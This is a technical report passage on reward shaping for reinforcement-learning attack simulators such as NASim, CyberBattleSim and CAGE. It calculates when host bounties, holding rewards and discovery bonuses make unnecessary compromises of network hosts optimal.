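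The effect of ignoring the step limit depends on how long the limit is. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that practical training always has a finite limit, H, which leaves the term γᴴΦ(s_H) in the return. With γ = 0.99, the factor γᴴ is 0.37 for a limit of 100 steps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept the usual potential at a limit of 324 steps, where the factor is about 0.04, and calculated that this could change the difference between two policies' returns by at most 0.08 times the largest potential. At StochNASim's limit of 5,000 steps, the factor is practically zero. Without discounting, this term does not shrink as the limit grows.

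A more serious mistake is to take back the bounties when the agent succeeds but not when time runs out. Suppose an agent has one action left and holds 21 non-target hosts, with b = 5. Taking T brings 97 − 105 = −8. Using the action on a useless exploit with a reward of −3 ends the episode at the time limit with the potential intact and brings −3 + 103.95 − 105 = −4.05, so the agent does better by leaving the target alone. The same would happen if the agent kept the bounties when it gave up, so a designer has to check every way an episode can end.

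Sometimes the time limit is only a training convenience and the real task has no deadline. Many learning algorithms then add an estimate of what the agent would have earned by continuing from the last state, s_N. In this case the potential should keep its usual value at the limit. Under shaping, the value of continuing is V(s_N) − Φ(s_N), where V(s_N) is the value under the base reward, so adding it cancels the Φ(s_N) left over from the shaping rewards. Setting the potential to zero as well would subtract Φ(s_N) twice.

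### The break-even bounty

The earlier shaping reward of 3 for B broke the conditions of the theorem but left the optimal policy unchanged. Whether a bounty without repayment does the same depends on its size. Suppose an agent can carry on towards its target, with an expected return of V from that point, or first spend one action, at cost c, on a host that does nothing for its goal. The detour returns b − c + γV, so it is better than carrying on if

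b − c > (1 − γ)V

The left side is the net reward for the break-in, and the right side is the value lost by receiving everything else one step later. An agent that holds A has V = 97 and c = 3, so the detour through B increases its return if b is more than 3 + 0.97 = 3.97. A bounty of 5 exceeds this threshold by 1.03. The margin in the table is this excess discounted to the start, 1.02.

The break-even bounty rises with the value of the target and falls as the discount factor approaches 1:

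- With γ = 1, delay costs nothing and any bounty above 3 makes the detour worthwhile.
- With γ = 0.95, the break-even bounty is 7.85.
- If the target paid 20 instead of 100, V would be 17 and the break-even bounty 3.17.
- To make a bounty of 5 harmless by raising the target's reward alone, the designer would have to raise it to more than 203.

Extra bystanders do not change the threshold. If one detour raises the agent's return, so does each further one, because V always stays below (b − c)/(1 − γ), which is 200 here. With a bounty of 5, an agent that holds A and can reach ten hosts like B takes all ten before it takes T, which raises its return from that point from 97 to about 107.

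A detour that takes more actions needs a larger bounty to be worthwhile. If the agent had to scan B first, and the scan reduced its reward by 1, it would collect the bounty later and reach T two steps late. The break-even bounty would then be 5.96, so a bounty of 5 would not make the detour worthwhile.

Exploits that can fail have a similar effect. Suppose an exploit against B succeeds with probability p and costs c on every attempt. An attempt returns pb − c + γV on average if the agent then carries on, so the condition becomes

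pb − c > (1 − γ)V

and the break-even bounty is (c + (1 − γ)V)/p. The formula is the same if the agent keeps trying until it succeeds. It is equivalent to replacing c with the average cost of a success, c/p, and allowing for the longer average delay. At p = 0.8 the break-even bounty is 4.96, so a bounty of 5 is only just enough to make B worth attacking. At p = 0.5 it is 7.94. An equal bounty for every host thus draws the agent to the bystanders that are easiest to break into, whether or not they matter to the test.

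### Always safe, safe below a threshold, or harmful

These calculations show that a reward for compromising hosts does not change which policies are optimal if it has the potential-based form and includes the terminal term that cancels the remaining potential. This holds for any size of b, and the designer does not need to know anything about the network.

A bounty without repayment is safe if it is less than the break-even value for every irrelevant host. In the three-host network, a bounty of 3.50 does no harm because the direct route remains the only optimal one. To find the break-even value, the designer has to know the exploit costs, the success rates, the discount factor and V, but V is largely what training is supposed to discover. Any of these can also differ in the next network.

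A bounty above the break-even value is harmful because it makes breaking into an irrelevant host part of the optimal policy. More training does not fix this, since a better-trained agent will take B more reliably. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same distinction for rewards written by language models: a one-time bonus for a milestone prevents the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but it can still change which course of action the agent prefers.

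If the agent may give up at any time, V is never negative. The break-even bounty for a host that leads nowhere is therefore at least the penalty for the exploit, and this holds without computing V. A smaller bounty cannot make a dead end like B worth taking.

The bounty can still change other decisions. In the earlier example, file host C has a one per cent chance of holding the password. Entering C returns −2.04 on average, so the agent should give up. A bounty of 2.50 raises the average return to 0.46, and entering C becomes optimal.

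### Hosts that the defender restores

So far, we have assumed that a compromised host stays compromised. In a simulator with an active defender, the defender may reset the host to a clean state. If the agent receives the bounty for every compromise, it can then compromise the same host again and collect another bounty.

Suppose the defender restores hosts so often that the agent always has one to retake, at a cost of 3 and for a bounty of 5. The agent then gains 2 per step, and doing this forever gives a discounted return of 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200, compared with 97 for taking T. In general, retaking hosts forever gives a higher return than finishing if (b − c)/(1 − γ) > V. This is the same break-even condition as before, so the threshold for the bounty is still 3.97, but exceeding it does much more harm. A single detour through B gains the agent 1.03 and only delays the attack on T, while endless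 retaking gains it 103 and prevents the attack altogether.

With fewer hosts to retake, the agent has to wait, which lowers its return. If B is the only restored host and the agent spends every other step on a scan with a reward of −1, the cycle is worth about 51, so the agent does better by taking T.

Potential-based shaping prevents this by giving the agent a negative reward when it loses a host. With Φ equal to 5 for each host currently held, an agent that holds A and B receives a shaping reward of −5.05 when the defender restores B, and 4.90 when the agent retakes B. The discounted total over the two steps is −0.20, before subtracting the penalty for the exploit. Although the defender causes the loss, the negative reward does not distort the agent's choices, because the shaping rewards still cancel over the whole episode.

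Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a reward that lacks this penalty, though in navigation rather than simulated attacks. Their agents had to find a way through a barrier on a 9 × 9 grid. One group received potential-based shaping based on straight-line distance to the goal. Another received a bonus for every step that reduced the distance and no penalty for moving away, so an agent could collect the bonus repeatedly by stepping back and forth. Agents with the bonus learned neither task in any of their 20 runs. With potential-based shaping, agents learned the easier task in all ten runs, with an average final success rate of 97 per cent. On the harder task, where the barrier was lava, they failed to learn in three of ten runs, and the average was 61 per cent.

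The experiment covers only two small tasks and one learning algorithm, but both groups used the same distance signal, so the difference comes from the form of the reward. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar failure in robot soccer, where a reward for getting the ball led a robot to touch it continually and never try to score.

Many designers would give the bounty for each host only once per episode to stop the agent from collecting it repeatedly. But a one-time bounty that is never taken back is still subject to the break-even condition. It also makes the reward depend on the past, since two states with the same hosts under control can differ in which bounties the agent has already collected. The simulator's state therefore has to include the record of past compromises.

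A potential can use the same record. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the theorem to potentials that depend on the history of visited states. A designer can therefore set Φ to b times the number of distinct hosts the agent has compromised so far in the episode, and to zero when the episode ends. Φ then doesn't fall when a host is restored or rise again when the agent retakes it.

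A potential based on past compromises guides the agent less well than one based on the hosts it currently holds, and the two are equally safe. If the defender restores the pivot A before the agent has taken T, the agent needs A again, but only the potential based on current hosts gives it credit for retaking A.

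## One-time rewards in published attack simulators

None of the published reward functions discussed here deducts its one-time rewards at the end of the episode. These rewards therefore lack potential-based shaping's unconditional guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same, and if they are large enough, they can make it optimal to compromise a host that is irrelevant to the goal. To check this, a designer has to know which event triggers the reward, how many actions lead to that event and what penalties those actions carry. The designer also has to consider the stated goal, because a reward for spreading through a network does not distort a task that consists of spreading.

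These sizes can be fairly arbitrary. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (2026), a study of agents that defend networks, warns that dense rewards draw "potentially arbitrary numerical equivalences" between network states and actions, and that the risk of undesirable behaviour grows with the scale and complexity of the task. If a simulator gives a reward of 5 for a host and a penalty of 3 for an exploit, one host offsets one and two-thirds exploits, whether or not the designer intended that ratio.

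The thresholds below were calculated for this report from the published values. The calculations use a discount factor of 0.99 unless stated otherwise and assume that the agent already knows which exploits work on a host. Having to scan the host first would raise the thresholds.

### NASim

NASim, which Schwartz and Kurniawati released in 2019, rewards the agent with the value of any newly compromised host minus the cost of the action, as Schwartz's earlier simulator did. *Behaviour-Diverse Automatic Penetration Testing* describes the agent's objective as compromising all target hosts with positive value while minimizing the number or cost of actions. According to NASim's documentation, the result of every action has a value of 0 by default, so the agent gains value only from outcomes to which the scenario assigns one.

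If only the targets have a positive value, the reward is goal-only and there is no intermediate reward to check. Many scenarios also give ordinary hosts a small value. These values are better understood as host bounties than as rewards for reaching a target, because the episode ends once the agent has taken the sensitive hosts, even if it has left other hosts alone.

Whether such a one-time reward encourages unnecessary compromise depends on its size relative to the action costs. Suppose that every action costs 1, exploits never fail, and full control of an ordinary host earns a reward of 1. Full control takes an exploit and a privilege escalation, which together cost 2, so the agent gets a higher return by leaving alone any ordinary host it doesn't need for its goal.

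Suppose the scenario also gives a reward of 1 for each host that the agent discovers by scanning from a host it controls. Taking a bystander with three undiscovered neighbours then earns a reward of 4 for actions with a total cost of 3 (an exploit, an escalation and a scan). The three steps of delay reduce the value of the rest of the task by about 3 per cent, so taking the bystander is worthwhile if the rest is worth less than about 32. Neither reward would be enough alone, so a designer who compares each reward with the costs separately would miss this incentive.

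### StochNASim

Simon and colleagues (2025) assign a value of 5 to ordinary hosts and 100 to sensitive ones. Exploits and privilege escalations carry a penalty of 3 and succeed 90% of the time, while scans carry a penalty of 1 and always succeed if their preconditions hold. The agent must gain root access, meaning full control, on two sensitive hosts. Except for network size, these parameters follow the original NASim benchmark, so the calculations also apply to NASim scenarios that use the same values and reward the same events.

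Simon and colleagues describe the 5 as a modest reward for gaining access, but their reward equation gives the agent a host's value only when a privilege escalation succeeds. An exploit that gains ordinary user access adds no reward and subtracts 3. The agent can receive the reward only once per host, because repeating a successful action has no further effect.

A bystander that the agent has not yet entered is therefore not worth taking. With a success rate of 0.9, the exploit and the escalation each carry an average penalty of 3.33, and the total of 6.67 exceeds the reward of 5. Discounting makes the detour worse because it delays later rewards. If the agent has one sensitive host left to take and can attack it directly, its expected return is 92.2, and the bystander's reward would have to exceed 8.76 to justify the detour.

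The earlier three-host network led to the opposite conclusion about a bounty of 5 because it treated the exploit and the escalation as one action with a cost of 3. StochNASim gives each its own cost and awards the bounty only after the escalation.

For a host on which the agent already has user access, only the cost of the escalation remains. By the break-even formula for exploits that can fail, the agent gains from escalating if the reward exceeds

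(3 + 0.01 × 92.2)/0.9 = 4.36

so a reward of 5 is enough. If both sensitive hosts remain, the expected return is 182.3 and the break-even reward rises to 5.36. The optimal policy therefore takes one sensitive host, goes back to escalate its privileges on the pivot, and only then takes the other. The extra escalation raises its expected return by 0.64.

This escalation does not compromise a new host, but it can give the agent full control of a machine when it does not need it. Escalation is sometimes necessary, because scanning a subnet for new hosts requires root access on a host in that subnet, so an agent that still has to find a sensitive host may need to escalate on its pivot. The escalation is unnecessary only when the agent knows where the remaining sensitive host is and can already reach it.

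If the simulator had given the reward of 5 for user access instead, the break-even reward of 4.36 would have applied to new hosts too. With one sensitive host left, an optimal agent would then enter every ordinary host it could exploit. The networks have five to eight hosts, at most six of them ordinary, but the same rule in a network of hundreds of hosts would produce hundreds of unnecessary break-ins. Anyone assessing such a simulator has to check which level of access triggers the reward.

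The equation also adds a bonus for each host that a subnet scan reveals for the first time, but the parameter summary does not give its size. If the bonus were 1, an agent with one sensitive host left would gain from breaking into a bystander, escalating and scanning only if at least six undiscovered hosts lay behind it. No StochNASim network has that many left at this point, because each has at most eight hosts and the agent already knows the entry host, the bystander and the two sensitive hosts.

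Without discounting, three undiscovered hosts would suffice. This case matters because Simon and colleagues chose their training settings by the average undiscounted reward over 100 test episodes. On that measure, an unnecessary escalation on a pivot adds 1.67 on average. The two sensitive hosts add 200, so an agent that even occasionally failed to reach them would lose far more. But among agents that always succeed, those that also escalate on their pivots score slightly higher.

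### NASimJax and the reward for discovery

Simon and colleagues (2026) kept this reward structure in NASimJax but changed the values. The agent receives 50 for a sensitive host and 1 for a newly discovered host, and the action costs remain 1 and 3. An episode ends when the agent has the required privileges on all sensitive hosts. They describe the discovery reward as a mild incentive for exploration.

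NASimJax's general formula adds the host value after any successful privilege escalation, not just on sensitive hosts. If the formula applied to ordinary hosts, it would heavily reward unnecessary compromise. With the discount factor of 0.995 that most of the experiments use, and exploits that never fail, compromising an ordinary host when one sensitive host remains would be worthwhile for a reward of only about 6.5, and the reward would be 50.

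Two other details suggest that ordinary hosts carry no reward. Simon and colleagues call the reward of 50 the sensitive host reward, and they scale rewards by a "theoretical maximum return", which they calculate as the number of sensitive hosts times the host value. In a network of 26 hosts, about four of them sensitive, that maximum would be about 200. If every host carried a reward of 50, the maximum would be 1,300.

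A discovery reward could also encourage break-ins, though less directly than a host bounty. In StochNASim, a subnet scan needs root access on a host in the subnet, and NASimJax follows the same core structure. Breaking in to run a scan could therefore be worthwhile for the agent if the discovery reward exceeds the penalties for gaining the extra access.

The number of new hosts needed to justify the effort depends on the agent's existing access. The thresholds below apply when the agent has one sensitive host left and can take it with one exploit and one escalation.

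| Access to the host | Actions needed before the reward | Cost | New hosts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | scan | 1 | 2 |
| User | escalation, scan | 4 | 5 |
| None | exploit, escalation, scan | 7 | 8 |

These thresholds are high for the published networks. Simon and colleagues distribute 16 hosts over 7 subnets, 26 over 10 or 40 over 16, an average of fewer than three hosts per subnet, so a scan of one subnet would rarely reveal eight new hosts. If a scan also covered neighbouring subnets, it might do so in the largest and most densely connected networks. The discovery reward is therefore safe because of the networks' layout, not because of the reward's form. In a network with 50 machines in every subnet, the same reward of 1 would make it optimal to compromise an unnecessary host just to discover its neighbours.

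Scaling rewards during training does not affect these comparisons, because it divides every reward and cost in an episode by the same number.

It is also unclear how often a break-in in NASimJax would count as goal-irrelevant. Each host is sensitive with a probability of 0.15 or 0.20, depending on the configuration, and Simon and colleagues do not list sensitivity among a host's properties. If the agent can't see which hosts are sensitive, compromising an unexamined one has at least a 0.15 chance of earning 50, an average of at least 7.5, against a penalty of 6. Even if it can see this for the hosts it has discovered, there may be other sensitive hosts it has not found yet. The number of sensitive hosts varies between networks, and the agent's observations do not include the current network's settings. Much of the spreading by a NASimJax agent is therefore a search for targets, which the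 goal-only reward would also encourage.

### CyberBattleSim and goals of ownership

Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) introduced CyberBattleSim, a highly abstract simulation of an attacker moving through a company network. The network is made up of nodes, which are machines and other resources. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) describes three kinds of action. The attacker can exploit a weakness on a node it holds to obtain credentials, do the same on another node, or use credentials to connect to a node and take it over. The reward depends on the kind of action, its result and the value of the node.

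Kunz and colleagues describe the attacker's general goal as taking ownership of a portion of the network. In the ten-node example network they use for their experiments, the goal is to take ownership of critical nodes such as cloud storage. Judging the same reward against each goal leads to different conclusions.

If the goal is to own a portion of the network, a reward for each new node is part of the base reward. Suppose the agent has to own six of the ten nodes. Any node then brings it closer to its goal, including one like B that leads nowhere, and an optimal agent takes the six that are easiest to compromise. Only a seventh compromise would be irrelevant to the goal, and it can't happen if the episode ends with the sixth. Such a simulator may be a good model of an attacker who wants to spread, for example to encrypt as many machines as possible. It is a poor test of whether an agent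 would leave bystanders alone, because any node can count toward the goal.

If the goal is to take particular critical nodes, any reward for taking other nodes (bystanders) is a host bounty. Its effect depends on the penalties for actions and on when the episode ends. According to Kunz and colleagues, the agent loses reward for impossible actions and earns reward for valid ones according to their effectiveness, and an episode ends after a number of steps. If the episode continues after the agent has taken the critical nodes, the agent can take them first and use the remaining steps for bystanders. Taking a bystander then doesn't delay the main reward, so it is worthwhile whenever its reward exceeds the penalties for the actions needed, however valuable the critical nodes are.

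A bounty that is harmless when the episode ends at the target can be harmful when the episode continues. In the three-host network, a bounty of 3.50 was safe because taking B delayed the reward of 97 for taking T by a step. If the episode continued after T, the agent would take T first and then gain 0.50 by taking B. Some designers replace all negative rewards with zero to stabilise training. This would further lower the threshold at which a bounty becomes harmful, because the only penalty for a valid but useless exploit would be the time it takes.

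Kunz and colleagues also train a defender, whose reward at each step is the negative of the attacker's. When the attacker compromises a bystander, the defender therefore loses reward equal to that machine's bounty, even if nobody outside the simulation would care about the machine. A defender trained this way may spend effort protecting nodes that matter only because the attacker is rewarded for compromising them.

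*Threat Models and Reward Function*, part of the documentation for the later extension C-CyberBattleSim, lists weights for owning and discovering nodes, fixed rewards for privilege escalation, for gaining visibility and for collecting and exfiltrating data, and a reward for winning the episode. It also lists penalties for the cost of exploitation and for various failed or redundant actions. A single bystander can trigger several of the positive rewards, so their sum is the number to compare with the cost. Because the weights are separate, the designer can match the reward to the attacker's goal, for example by setting the weight for owning nodes to zero when the goal is to exfiltrate one file.

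*Behaviour-Diverse Automatic Penetration Testing* makes gaining footholds an explicit second objective. In a modified version of CAGE, a series of challenges built on the simulator CybORG, its agents receive one reward for compromising the target hosts with few actions and another for each host on which they gain higher privileges. The paper calls the conflict between these objectives "depth vs breadth". It measures the number of actions needed to reach the target and the number of hosts accessed, which shows how far each agent spread.

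Designers usually combine two such objectives in a weighted sum, which produces a host bounty whose size depends on the weights. The break-even bounty is the same for every identical bystander, so as a designer raises the weight on footholds, an optimal agent that can reach ten such hosts switches from taking none of them to taking all ten, and no weight makes exactly three the best number to take.

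To find policies in between, the paper's method measures how far a policy falls short of the best result so far on each objective, weights these shortfalls, and uses the largest as the policy's score. In the experiments, this method found better combinations of speed and breadth than the weighted sum did. The comparison used only one modified simulator, but it supports treating breadth as a separate objective when a client wants some of it, since a bounty gives little control over how much breadth results.

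### Rewards without a host bounty

Some recent studies reward the agent only for the result. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator called NetSecGame to test whether attack agents still succeed when a network's addresses change. The agent starts on a random machine in an office subnet. It has to reach the server subnet, find the server that holds the data, gain access to it and send the data to a machine on the internet. The agent receives 100 for success and loses 1 for each step, and the configuration also sets penalties of 10 for failure and 5 for a false positive.

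This reward function does not reward controlling a host, so an agent gains nothing by compromising a bystander. Close to the goal, an unnecessary break-in lowers the return by about 2, half from the step itself and half from delaying the reward of 100. This is an even smaller loss than the one from the detour through B.

One of the study's agents did not train on this reward alone. Because success is rare, Ondřej and colleagues gave their double deep Q-network (DDQN), an agent that learns to estimate the value of each action, an extra reward for changing the state:

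r = (R + 50)/10 if the action changes the state, and r = (R − 50)/10 if it does not

Here R is the simulator's reward. The formula was meant to encourage state changes and discourage redundant actions. In NetSecGame, the state consists of the networks, hosts, services, data and firewall blocks the agent has discovered, and the hosts it controls. Taking control of a bystander host therefore changes the state and earns (−1 + 50)/10 = 4.9. Finding that host's services earns another 4.9. Completing the task earns about 15.

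The extra reward therefore encourages the agent to seek every new fact and every new host. Delaying the final reward of 15 by one step lowers its discounted value by 0.15, while a state change earns 4.9. An agent that carried out 20 unnecessary state-changing actions before finishing would have a discounted return of about 101, compared with 15 for finishing at once. If the step limit allows it, the optimal policy is to make all the available state changes before delivering the data.

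The penalty for leaving the state unchanged does not discourage breaking into useless machines, because a break-in changes the state. It applies only to repeated scans and other actions without effect. The bonus is also not potential-based. An action that reveals five hosts earns the same 50 as one that reveals a single host, so two routes to the same knowledge can earn different totals.

Ondřej and colleagues evaluate their agents by win rate, return and number of steps. An agent that took every machine before delivering the data would have the same win rate as one that went straight to the server. The number of steps would show the difference most directly, but a high number could also mean that the agent searched inefficiently. Counting the hosts the agent controls at the end would distinguish unnecessary compromise from inefficient search.

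The same study also addresses rare success without changing the reward. A deep Q-network (DQN) agent stores past experience and learns from random samples of it. One of the study's DQN variants keeps a second store for steps that made progress or completed the task, and learns from a mixture of both stores. The agent trains on useful steps more often, but the simulator's reward for each step stays the same, so a bystander is still not worth compromising.

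This method can bias the agent's estimates when outcomes depend on chance. If an exploit works half the time and the agent reviews the successes more often than the failures, it will overestimate the exploit's success rate. This error comes from the learning process rather than the reward, so a designer can in principle correct it by giving the repeated examples less weight, whereas correcting the error from a bounty would mean removing the bounty from the reward.

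*The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) also rewards only results, but those results cover much more of the network. The simulator is built on the Meta Attack Language, which describes a system as a graph of possible attack steps. In the experiment, the agent receives a host's confidentiality score for reading its data and the host's integrity score for modifying the data. Both scores are between 1 and 5. Steps without an assigned value carry a penalty of 1. Harder steps fail more often, so their penalty is higher on average.

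Nyberg and colleagues state that the attacker should reach its goal steps "while avoiding steps not needed to achieve the goal". The reward function fits this aim because the agent gets no reward just for controlling a host. But every host in the scenario holds rewarded data, and the episode ends only when the agent has carried out all the rewarded steps, so the task requires it to compromise the entire network.

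On 15 network variants not used in its training, the trained agent had an average return of −301, compared with −717 for breadth-first search, which explores the graph level by level, −736 for a random agent and −797 for depth-first search. If every episode ran to its end, all four agents collected the same positive rewards, so the differences come from penalised steps, and the trained agent took about 416 fewer of them than breadth-first search. It had learned to avoid unnecessary steps, but the experiment could not test whether it would avoid unnecessary hosts.

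All these returns are negative, so an agent that could give up at the start would do better than any of the four. Here the rule that ends the episode makes the agent finish the task. To study bystanders in the MAL Simulator, a designer could create a goal-only reward by assigning a value to the data on a single host and keeping the penalty of 1 for everything else.

### Verdicts on the published rewards

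In the table, "harmful" means the optimal policy includes a compromise or an escalation that does not help achieve the stated goal. "Part of the task" means the stated goal requires the agent to spread.

| Simulator and case | Stated goal | Intermediate reward | Size against cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASim, ordinary hosts worth 0 | Compromise all target hosts | None | Nothing to compare | Safe |
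| NASim, ordinary hosts with a value | Compromise the sensitive hosts | The value of each host | Depends on the scenario; add any discovery reward | Safe only below the threshold |
| StochNASim, host not yet entered | Root access on two sensitive hosts | 5 for root access | Average cost 6.67; break-even reward 8.76 | Safe below the threshold |
| StochNASim, user access already held | Root access on two sensitive hosts | 5 for root access | Average cost 3.33; break-even reward 4.36 with one sensitive host left | Harmful, by a small margin |
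| NASimJax | Required privileges on all sensitive hosts | 1 for each discovered host | A new break-in costs 7 and has to reveal eight hosts | Safe below the threshold in the published networks |
| CyberBattleSim, ownership goal | Own a portion of the network | Depends on node value | Each node counts towards the goal | Part of the task |
| CyberBattleSim, critical nodes | Own particular nodes | Depends on node value | Only the cost of the actions counts if the episode continues after the goal | Harmful if the reward exceeds that cost |
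| Exfiltration study, simulator's reward | Send data to an outside machine | None | An unnecessary break-in loses about 2 | Safe |
| Exfiltration study, DDQN agent | Send data to an outside machine | 50 for a state change, −50 for none, before division by 10 | A gain of 49 against a delay cost of about 1.5 | Harmful |
| MAL Simulator experiment | Read and modify the data on every host | None | Every host holds rewarded data | Part of the task |

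## Rewards for holding hosts and for completing attack stages

The agent receives a host bounty once per host. Some simulators instead reward the agent on every turn for each host it controls. Even a small reward for holding hosts can change the optimal policy, because it adds up over a long episode. Some designers reward the agent for completing stages of an attack, such as reaching a new part of the network. A stage reward can also lead to unnecessary damage if the stage does not help the agent reach its target.

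### Why a holding reward is not a potential

A scan that reveals nothing new changes neither the network nor the agent's knowledge, so it is a one-step loop. A holding reward is positive for that step, so it fails the loop test. With discounting, potential-based shaping that counts compromised hosts gives a negative reward for the same step.

In the three-host network, a holding reward can stop the agent from ever attacking its target. Suppose the designer adds a holding reward of 2 per step for each host other than T, and a scan costs 1. An agent that holds A gets 97 + 2 = 99 for taking T at once, which ends the episode. If it runs useless scans forever, it gains 1 per step, or 100 in total. If it takes B first and then scans forever, it gains 298. The bystander is now worth more to the agent than the target. (This and the other calculations in this section are original unless a source is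 named.)

A holding reward is closely related to a bounty. Let h be the holding reward per host and n(s) the number of hosts held in state s, and set Φ(s) = −h × n(s)/(1 − γ). The reward for a step is then

h × n(s′) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + h × [n(s′) − n(s)]/(1 − γ)

The first bracket is potential-based, so it does not affect which policies are optimal in a task that never ends. The rest is a one-time reward of h/(1 − γ) for each host gained and an equal deduction for each host lost. With a discount factor of 0.99, a holding reward of 1 per step is therefore equivalent to a one-time reward of 100 per host, the same as the reward for T.

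In an undiscounted episode of fixed length, a host that earns h per step is worth h times the number of steps left. A server that earns 1 per step is worth 80 with 80 steps left and 5 with 5 steps left, so breaking into an irrelevant server can be worthwhile early in an episode but not later.

Because of the deduction for lost hosts, a holding reward gives the agent no reason to let hosts go in order to retake them, whereas a bounty that it can collect repeatedly could give it one. If a defender restores a host and the agent retakes it, the agent only resumes earning what it would have earned anyway.

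### Held hosts and disruption in CAGE Challenge 2

CAGE Challenge 2 is a CybORG-based competition for automated network defenders that TTCP, an international defence research programme, ran from April to July 2022. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a network with five user hosts, three enterprise servers, three operational hosts and an operational server that is critical to a manufacturing plant. On each turn, the defender loses 0.1 for every host and 1 for every server on which the attacker has administrator access. It also loses 1 whenever it restores a machine to a clean state and 10 if the attacker disrupts the operational server.

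These amounts make sense for a defender, who has reason to want every machine clean. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) says the CAGE challenges aim to build defenders that can counter attackers crafted for each scenario. To train an attacker, researchers often reverse the sign. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) describes an attacker reward made up of the defender's penalties, except the one for restoring machines. It describes the attacker's objective as compromising the operational server and persistently disrupting it, but under the reversed reward the attacker also earns a holding reward for every other machine.

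How much unnecessary compromise this encourages depends on whether the attacker must repeat the disruption to keep earning 10 per turn. The challenge's two scripted attackers do repeat it. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, who fixed several of the simulator's bugs, write in a developer guide reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *cyborg_plus_plus* that repetition is unnecessary, because the penalty of 10 recurs every turn until the defender restores the server.

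Suppose there is no defender and no discounting, an episode lasts 100 turns, and every action succeeds. Taking another host that the attacker has already discovered requires three actions: a scan of its services, an exploit and a privilege escalation. If the attacker had to repeat the disruption to keep earning its reward, it would give up 30 in reward during those three turns. An extra server would be worthwhile only if the attacker could hold it for more than 30 turns. A user host would never be worthwhile, since it can earn at most 10 in an episode.

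Because the disruption persists, a detour incurs the loss of 30 only if it delays the disruption. As in a CyberBattleSim episode that continues after the goal, the optimal policy is to go straight to the operational server, disrupt it, and then take every other machine, even the user hosts worth 0.1 per turn.

In the guide's description of the network, the attacker starts on one user host, then takes another, one of two enterprise servers, a third enterprise server, and finally the operational server. That leaves seven machines it does not need: three user hosts, one enterprise server and three operational hosts. Foley and colleagues describe the operational hosts as the only way to the operational server, but according to the guide the direct scripted attacker, B-line, never touches them.

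The direct route takes about 15 turns, which leaves 85 turns of disruption for a reward of 850. Taking the seven other machines afterwards, starting with the spare server, adds about 125. Taking the spare server on the way would lower the total, because its reward would start at most about 15 turns sooner, while delaying the disruption would lose 30.

Neither scripted attacker behaves this way. B-line takes the direct route but then spends its turns repeating the disruption. Meander compromises each subnet completely before moving on. The three unneeded user hosts alone delay it by nine turns, which loses 90 in reward and can earn back at most 30. An experiment with these attackers therefore gives little indication of what an agent trained to maximise the reward would do.

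Breaking into a machine that leads nowhere may still help the attacker when there is a defender. The defender can act on only one machine per turn, so if it responds there, it leaves the operational server alone. Such a diversion is relevant to the goal because it raises the attacker's expected return even if only the disruption is rewarded. Without a defender, the same break-in is worth nothing under a goal-only reward.

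### CyGym and attackers that aim to stay

*CyGym* gives the designer more control over which machines earn a holding reward. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2025), in *CyGym*, define the attacker's reward at each time step as

r_A(a, x) = Σ r(x_i) + ζ(a)

Here x_i is the state of device i, r(x_i) is the reward for that device and ζ(a) is the cost of action a. Because the formula adds ζ(a), the value must be negative to discourage an action. The reward for a device is zero if the attacker has not compromised it. Otherwise it can depend on the level of access and on what the device is, for example whether it holds sensitive data.

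A designer can therefore give a value of zero to a compromised laptop that holds nothing of interest, which CAGE 2's flat amounts do not allow. If every compromised device earns a positive amount, the same problem returns. Suppose the attacker has nothing more valuable to do, and taking a device has an action cost of 3 and earns 0.05 per step. The break-in is then worthwhile if more than 60 steps remain. Action costs prevent unnecessary break-ins in short episodes but may not in long ones.

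Lanier and Vorobeychik also reward probes that discover new devices, but the traffic from those probes can expose the attacker. In their simulator, the defender can train a detector on normal network traffic and reset devices that appear to be the source of malicious activity, so an attacker that ranges widely risks losing the machines it holds. This deterrent comes from the simulated defender, so its strength depends on how well the detector works.

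The case study is Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign that has compromised critical infrastructure in the United States since at least mid-2021 and is known for stealthy, prolonged infiltration. For such an attacker, holding the right machines for a long time is arguably the task, so a reward at every step for holding them belongs in the base reward, but a reward for holding other machines still needs a justification.

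Sometimes the stated goal is to hold hosts. The documentation for C-CyberBattleSim includes a "Control" goal of gaining control over as many nodes as possible. The episode ends when the agent fully controls every controllable node it can reach from its starting point, so taking control of each of those nodes is part of the task.

### Reward machines

Rewarding an agent for each host it holds ignores what a tester knows about the order of an attack. A reward machine can represent that order. It is a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. Each state stands for a stage of the task, such as "outside the network" or "inside the server subnet".

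At each step, a labelling function turns the agent's latest observation and action into a list of statements that are now true, such as "the agent holds a server". The reward machine uses this list and its current state to determine its next state and the agent's reward. The simplest reward machines give a fixed reward for each transition.

In the three-host network, a reward machine could have the states "outside", "inside" and "done". It moves to "inside" when the agent takes A, with a reward of 5, and to "done" when the agent takes T. Taking B doesn't change the state and earns nothing. The direct route returns 98.03 and the detour 94.10. The gap of 3.93 is the same as under the goal-only reward because every route to T collects the 5 on its first action. If the machine had another state for holding both A and B and gave another 5 for reaching it, that reward would act as a host bounty,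 and the detour would again be optimal.

Like a one-time bounty, a machine's reward depends on past events, so designers usually give the agent the machine's state as an extra input.

Li, Dai and Yan (2024) used reward machines to train attackers in CyberBattleSim. Simon and colleagues (2025) describe the method as encoding domain knowledge by giving the agent intermediate rewards when it moves between predefined states. According to Potteiger and colleagues, the agent's policy also received the machine's state so that it would learn in fewer training steps. Whether such a machine encourages unnecessary break-ins depends on its transitions and the size of their rewards. A transition for entering a new subnet rewards the agent once per subnet, however many hosts the subnet contains, while a separate transition for each node gives the agent a reason to take them all.

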